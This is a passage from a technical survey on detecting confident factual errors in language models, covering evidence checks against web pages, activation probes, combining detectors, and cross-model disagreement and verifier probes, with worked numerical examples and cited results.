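A sample of 500 questions would be small for measuring how many confident errors a detector catches. Huang and colleagues' figures imply that tuned Llama-3.1-8B gets about 38% of TriviaQA questions wrong, and Tan and colleagues found that about a fifth of the model's errors were confident. At those rates, 500 questions would yield about 40 confident errors. If a detector caught 40% of them, that estimate would have a margin of error of 15 percentage points.

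### Pages that repeat the mistake

A search can also return pages that make the same mistake as the model. This is most likely for common misconceptions, because the model may have learned the mistake from those pages. Such pages do not count towards coverage, since they do not lead to the right answer. They are worse than no results, because the verifier will probably treat the error as supported and may flag a correct answer that contradicts them. Counting the pages for and against a claim does not help if most repeat the misconception.

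*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a shared false source by changing one figure in the financial passages that a model used to answer questions. The model's accuracy fell from 50% to zero, but the average agreement between its samples rose slightly, from 0.55 to 0.59. Checking against the altered passage caught 35% of the errors, while checking against the original caught 77%. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, the two checks caught 68% and 90% respectively.

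The altered passage may still have exposed some errors because the model misread it or miscalculated, and so gave an answer that did not match even the false figure. The experiment also appears to be small, since the reported p-value for the first model fits a test on about 60 errors. The original passage exposed 25 of these that the altered passage did not. The average agreement of 0.59 suggests that many of these errors would not count as confident under a strict threshold. The results support checking against an independent source, but they do not show how often real web pages repeat a model's mistake.

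Pages that agree are independent evidence only if they got their information from different places. A table of measured densities is better evidence about metals than several blogs that may have copied one another. For obscure subjects, the more common problem is probably that no page states the fact. Coverage could therefore be low for both misconceptions and obscure facts, and a single average wouldn't show that the causes differ.

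### A test on confident errors

To test recovery, researchers would start with a graded confident subset that includes both right and wrong answers, and search for evidence on every one. They would save each answer's query, the pages found, and the verifier's score and verdict. Annotators who know the reference answer but not the verdict would then decide whether the pages settle the question, leave it open or contain the same mistake. The log for the 600 errors in the invented example might look like this.

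| Search result | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the question | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| Leaves it open | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Repeats the mistake | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 240 | 360 | 600 |

The check misses 360 errors, 240 because of the search and 120 because of the verifier, so an engineer would look at the search first. Any flags in the lower two rows would need a separate count, because the evidence did not justify them. With 600 errors, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for coverage and recovery, and 5 for the catch rate.

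The earlier estimate that a perfect search would raise recovery to 67% assumes that the verifier does equally well on the errors the search currently misses. To test this, the researchers would run the verifier again, giving it a document that settles the question for each of the 600 errors. If it caught only 55%, the errors the search misses would be harder to verify, and a better search would help less than estimated.

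Running the same test on unconfident errors would show whether evidence checks work equally well regardless of the model's confidence. The verifier does not use that confidence, but confident errors may concern subjects with fewer or less reliable pages. If coverage were clearly lower for confident errors but the catch rate held steady, that would suggest the documents were the cause.

If they searched the open web, the researchers would also have to exclude pages that list the test questions with their answers. TriviaQA's questions come from trivia websites, so a search could find the answer key and make coverage look much higher than it would be for a user's own question.

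## Whether combining detectors catches more

An evidence check misses an error when it finds no useful document, and a probe misses one when the activations look normal. The two may miss different errors, so using both could catch more than either alone. To find out, researchers have to run every detector on the same confident answers and record which answers each one flags. They also have to compare the combination with the best single detector at the same false-alarm rate, because two detectors usually raise more false alarms than one.

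### What a second detector adds

Suppose a probe flags 150 of the 600 confident errors in the invented example, and an evidence check flags 240.

| Errors | Evidence check flags | Evidence check passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Probe passes | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Total | 240 | 360 | 600 |

Together, the two detectors catch 300 confident errors, or 50% of the total, compared with 40% for the evidence check alone. But each detector also flags 162 of the 5,400 correct answers. If both flag the same 12 correct answers, the pair raises 312 false alarms, a rate of 5.8% instead of 3% for either detector alone.

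An engineer could also loosen the evidence check's threshold until it raised 312 false alarms by itself. Under the normal curves used earlier, it would then catch about 52% of the errors, or 313. The pair catches 300, so adding the probe gains nothing over loosening the threshold. If the two detectors had only 60 errors in common, the pair would catch 330, or 55%, which is more than the loosened evidence check. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 60, since the probe catches a quarter of all errors and would catch a quarter of the 240 that the evidence check catches at its original threshold. The pair and the loosened evidence check would catch the same number if the overlap were about 77 errors.

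The normal curves can be badly wrong for a check that gives an all-or-nothing signal. Loosening such a check until it raised the extra 150 false alarms would catch only about 10 more errors, and the pair would be much better. Researchers should therefore measure the single detector's recovery at 5.8% directly.

Flagging an answer whenever either detector does is also a crude way to combine them. A weighted sum of their scores can do better, because two mild suspicions can add up to a flag. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances between the centres of each detector's two normal curves, in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between the two scores among answers of the same kind, right or wrong. With the best weights, the merged score has

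d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Here d₁ is 1.21 for the probe and d₂ is 1.63 for the evidence check. If the scores are uncorrelated, d is 2.03 and the merged score catches 56% of the errors at a 3% false-alarm rate. An overlap of 90 errors corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, at which the merged score catches 44%. At a correlation of 0.74, the probe adds nothing. The weights, like the thresholds, need to be set on separate data.

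### Errors that several detectors miss

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) gives enough detail to make this comparison with real detectors. Llama-3-8B answered 500 TriviaQA questions and got 205 wrong. Chauhan scored the answers by agreement between samples and by P(True), and set each threshold where the detector best separated right answers from wrong ones. The false alarms below follow from the published flag rates and the number of answers on which the two detectors disagreed.

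| Detector | Errors caught, of 205 | False alarms, of 295 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 142 (69%) | 58 (20%) |
| P(True) | 147 (72%) | 64 (22%) |
| Either | 170 (83%) | 93 (32%) |

Under the normal curves, the pair catches 2 to 5 percentage points more of the errors (4 to 11 errors) than sampling agreement would if it were loosened to a 32% false-alarm rate. Sampling agreement would then catch 78% to 81% of the errors, depending on whether the curves are fitted to its AUROC or to its result in the table. The pair's 11-point lead over P(True) alone therefore overstates the gain from combining detectors.

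Both detectors missed the same 35 errors, about twice the 18 expected if their misses were independent. These count as confident errors because they passed both a test of agreement and a test of the model's belief in its own answer. Chauhan calls such errors "entrenched" and expects that only a judge, a separate language model asked to review the answer, will catch them.

GPT-4o, used as the judge, flagged only about 4 of the 35 errors, so all three detectors missed about 31. This is the only count consistent with Chauhan's figures for how often GPT-4o disagreed with each of the other detectors and how those disagreements divide among the types of error. Yet over all the answers, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.844, tied for the highest of the 15 detectors tested.

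Some of the 31 may not be errors. The grading rule accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer, ignoring small differences such as capital letters and punctuation. A correct answer that was worded differently would count as an error, and no good detector would flag it. If the rule wrongly rejected 5% of the correct answers, about 15 of the 205 errors would be correct answers, and most of those would probably be among the 31. The errors that every detector misses are therefore the best ones to check by hand.

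Chauhan measures how well two detectors complement each other by the share of errors on which they disagree. That share can be high because one detector is bad. A coin toss disagrees with any detector on about half of the errors, but adding it to a good detector would mostly add false alarms. The highest share Chauhan found was 57%, for two detectors with AUROCs of only 0.67 and 0.63 at detecting Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors.

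Combining detectors also failed on questions that have no answer. All three of Chauhan's models answered about nine in ten of these questions, though only an admission of uncertainty counted as correct. No weighting of the detectors produced an AUROC above 0.61. For Llama, a probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.63 on these questions at layer 8 but only 0.43 at the final layer, so activations added a little information at best.

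Newer detectors share mistakes too. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a specialised judging model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol were both wrong on 4% of the items for one type of hallucination and on 11% to 13% for two others. Depending on the type, shared mistakes made up 13% to 50% of the items that at least one detector got wrong. If the mistakes had been independent, both detectors would have been wrong on roughly 3% of items at either end of that range. The overlap was largest on a type that the specialised models handled badly, where a second detector would be most useful. These counts include false alarms as well as missed errors.

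### Matching detectors to types of error

If errors have different causes, detectors that respond to different causes should complement each other. Tong and colleagues tested this by sorting errors into four types. They first used a simpler test of the knowledge behind each question and estimated the probability the model assigned to the right answer. On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, a probability below 0.25 meant the model had learned something false, and one between 0.25 and 0.75 meant it lacked the knowledge.

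Above 0.75, they assumed the model had the knowledge and looked at six new answers to the original question. If five or six were wrong, they blamed a distraction in the question. If two to four were wrong, they called the model's reasoning unstable. They left the few remaining errors unsorted. They used similar rules for GSM8K and DROP.

| Type of error | Detectors expected to do best | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
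|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False knowledge | Evidence checks | 5% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge | Sampling, probes, evidence checks | 43% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Distraction | Keyword test | 35% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable reasoning | Sampling, probes | 15% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

Only the distraction errors had to repeat across samples to qualify. Errors from false knowledge may also repeat, but the sorting rule did not include a test for this.

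The error types predict the results on ScientistQA better than those on TriviaQA. On ScientistQA, the keyword test did better on questions whose facts the model had learned, where distraction is more common. But it also did far better than the evidence checks on TriviaQA, even though false knowledge is much more common there than distraction. The types also can't help someone choose a detector for a new answer, because classifying an error requires knowing the right answer.

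Tong and colleagues then combined detectors on GSM8K, whose arithmetic errors include several types. They trained a small classifier to merge the keyword test with SelfCheckGPT, the sampling method, and tested it on questions that neither the detectors nor the classifier had seen. The combination had an AUROC of 0.821, which is 0.038 higher than SelfCheckGPT alone (0.783) and about 0.06 higher than the keyword test alone (about 0.76) on the same splits. The keyword test's score of 0.747 for Llama in their main results comes from a different way of splitting the data.

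Under the normal curves, that gain raises the share of all errors caught from 22% to 28% at a 3% false-alarm rate. The formula for merged scores implies a correlation of about 0.3 between the two detectors. Adding a probe to the keyword test gained only 0.004 to 0.014, and for Llama the implied correlation is nearly 0.8. This makes sense because the keyword test's classifier already uses the model's activations.

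Combining detectors did not always help. Merging the keyword test with SelfCheckGPT brought no improvement on ScientistQA. When Tong and colleagues instead fed the keyword test's measurements and a probe's activations into a single classifier, the AUROC for Qwen on TriviaQA was 0.866, compared with 0.902 for the keyword test alone.

The arithmetic gain probably doesn't carry over to confident errors. SelfCheckGPT, like other sampling methods, would add almost nothing on a confident subset, so the merged score would do little better than the keyword test.

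### Whether other models make the same errors

A second model could provide information that the first model's samples don't contain. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the full table of agreement between ten samples from one model, to estimate the best result that any score based on such agreement could achieve. The best existing scores were already close to this limit. The estimated limit rose when they added a table of agreement with a second model's answers, even in some cases where the second model was weaker.

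Disagreement between models can expose a confident error only if the other model does not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues counted how many of Qwen2.5-7B's confident errors (4,638 on TriviaQA and 952 on SciQ) other models repeated just as consistently.

| Other model | TriviaQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 20% |
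| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 16% |

When the other model did not repeat an error, it may still have been wrong, either because it gave a different wrong answer or because it gave the same one in only some of its samples. The 3B models probably repeat few of the errors because they seldom answer anything consistently. For the large models, the family seems to matter, since Qwen2.5 72B repeats more of the smaller Qwen model's errors than Llama 3.1 70B does.

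Simhi and colleagues found a similarly small overlap on questions that two models could both answer. Depending on the pair of models, both were wrong on 9% to 16% of the questions that at least one got wrong under a reworded prompt. Their description of the denominator is unclear, but it can't be all the questions both models knew, because each model got only 4% to 6% of its known TriviaQA questions wrong, so the shared errors could not reach 9% of that total.

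If both models make equally many errors, an overlap of 0.09 to 0.16 means that 17% to 28% of one model's errors are also errors for the other. That is low, but higher than expected by chance at error rates of 4% to 14%. Two different prompts to the same model gave a larger overlap of 0.29 to 0.47. These figures cover all errors on known questions, whether confident or not, and count any two wrong answers as a match.

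An error that is stable in one model may be unstable in another. Darshan and colleagues found 347 questions that two models, LLaDA and Dream, both got wrong. LLaDA repeated its wrong answer in at least two of three samples on 248 of them, and Dream did so on 84. The two groups shared 67 questions, close to the roughly 60 expected by chance. For this pair, the stability of one model's error barely predicts the stability of the other's.

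#### Disagreement among equals

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) built a detector on these differences. They used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. For one model's answers, let a be the average similarity among its own samples and b the average similarity between its samples and those of the other models. Its inconsistency is 1 − a, its disagreement with the others is a − b, and the score is their sum, 1 − b.

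Suppose a model always wrongly answers "aluminium". Of four other models, one always gives the same answer and three always answer "magnesium". If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers 0, then a is 1 and b is 0.25. The model's own inconsistency is 0, but its disagreement with the others is 0.75. If all four other models also answered "aluminium", both parts would be 0 and the detector would miss the error. A correct answer that only one model gives would score high and cause a false alarm.

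Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models separated wrong answers from right ones best when the model's own samples agreed. Even among the 5% of answers with the least variation, disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers. The combined score also beat the model's own inconsistency overall when both used ten samples, two from each of five models for the combined score and all ten from one model for inconsistency. The models were similar in size, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a much more knowledgeable second model. The paper presents the result for confident answers as distributions, not as the share of errors caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

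### Probing a second model

Tan and colleagues use a second model without asking it to answer the question. They give it the question and the first model's answer, record its activations, and train a probe on them. The combined score is

score = (1 − λ)s_M + λs_V

where s_M is the score from the probe on the original model, s_V is the score from the probe on the second model (the verifier), and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. They choose λ on validation data. The verifier only has to read the text once, whereas methods that compare answers need many new samples.

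For Qwen2.5-7B's confident errors, the gain from combining detectors depends heavily on the verifier. The estimates of recovery at a 3% false-alarm rate assume the normal curves.

| Verifier | SciQ, AUROC | SciQ, recovery | TriviaQA, AUROC | TriviaQA, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 29% | 0.866 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.836 | 31% | 0.871 | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 | 33% | 0.883 | 42% |
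| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 38% | 0.938 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 | 41% | 0.951 | 68% |

These recoveries may be too high for practical use, for the same reasons as Tan and colleagues' results with a single probe.

Across the four models tested, adding a verifier raised the mean AUROC on confident errors from 0.81 to 0.86. On inconsistent errors, it rose only from 0.91 to 0.94. When the probes came from the other question set, the mean on confident errors rose more, from 0.75 to 0.83.

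#### Different errors or more knowledge

Tan and colleagues chose this design because models seldom make the same confident errors, but a large verifier may help simply because it answers more questions correctly. A rough comparison from the table suggests that verifier size matters several times as much as model family. Replacing a Qwen verifier with a Llama verifier of about the same size adds 0.010 to 0.013, while replacing a 3B verifier with one of 70 or 72 billion parameters from the same family adds 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on TriviaQA.

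Varying λ helps show where the gain from combining probes comes from. At λ = 1, the score uses only the verifier's probe, so if the gain came only from a better verifier, λ = 1 would do as well as any mixture. If it came only from the probes making different errors, a mixture would beat both probes. Tan and colleagues plot AUROC against λ on SciQ. With the Qwen 3B verifier, the score beats the original probe only up to a λ of about 0.6, so the small verifier's probe alone is no better than the original. The mixture still helps, which suggests that the two probes miss partly different errors, but it raises AUROC on the test data by only 0.01.

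Larger verifiers do best at higher values of λ, where most of the information comes from the verifier. The models do make different errors, but these differences therefore seem to account for only a small part of the largest gains. Listing the large verifiers' scores at λ = 1 would show how much the original model's probe still adds.

On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 70B makes about a third as many errors as Qwen2.5-7B. Anyone who can run the larger model on every question could let it answer instead, so its answers would be a useful baseline for the combined probe. Using small verifiers, or several models of equal size, would better test whether combining models itself helps.

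### When to call a second model

Running a second model on every question can take a lot of computation. A 70-billion-parameter verifier needs about ten times as much as a 7-billion-parameter model to draw the same number of samples. To reduce this computation, Xue and colleagues measure disagreement between the first model's samples and set two thresholds. Their program accepts an answer if disagreement is below the lower threshold and rejects it if disagreement is above the upper one. It calls the verifier only for answers in between, then compares the two models' samples.

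With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, this rule kept 95% of the best possible gain in AUROC while calling the verifier on 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the question set. The best possible gain was 0.07 to 0.10.

The rule leaves confident errors unchecked, because the program accepts an answer when all the samples agree. In the invented example, the verifier would check only the 4,000 unconfident answers, whatever its budget, and recovery would be zero. If it instead checked 4,000 randomly chosen confident answers, it would see about 400 of the 600 confident errors. Hamidieh and colleagues criticise the rule for this reason, since their results show that a second opinion helps most when the first model's samples agree.

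A detector that takes little compute and still works on confident answers could choose which of them the evidence check examines. If an engineer loosens the invented probe until it flags 30% of the correct answers, it also flags 75% of the confident errors under the normal curves. The evidence check then has to examine about 2,070 answers instead of 6,000. If the two detectors' scores are independent, it catches about 180 of the 600 errors (30%) and raises about 49 false alarms (a rate of 0.9%). Used alone, with its threshold tightened to the same false-alarm rate, the evidence check would catch only about 23% of the errors and would have to examine all 6,000 answers.
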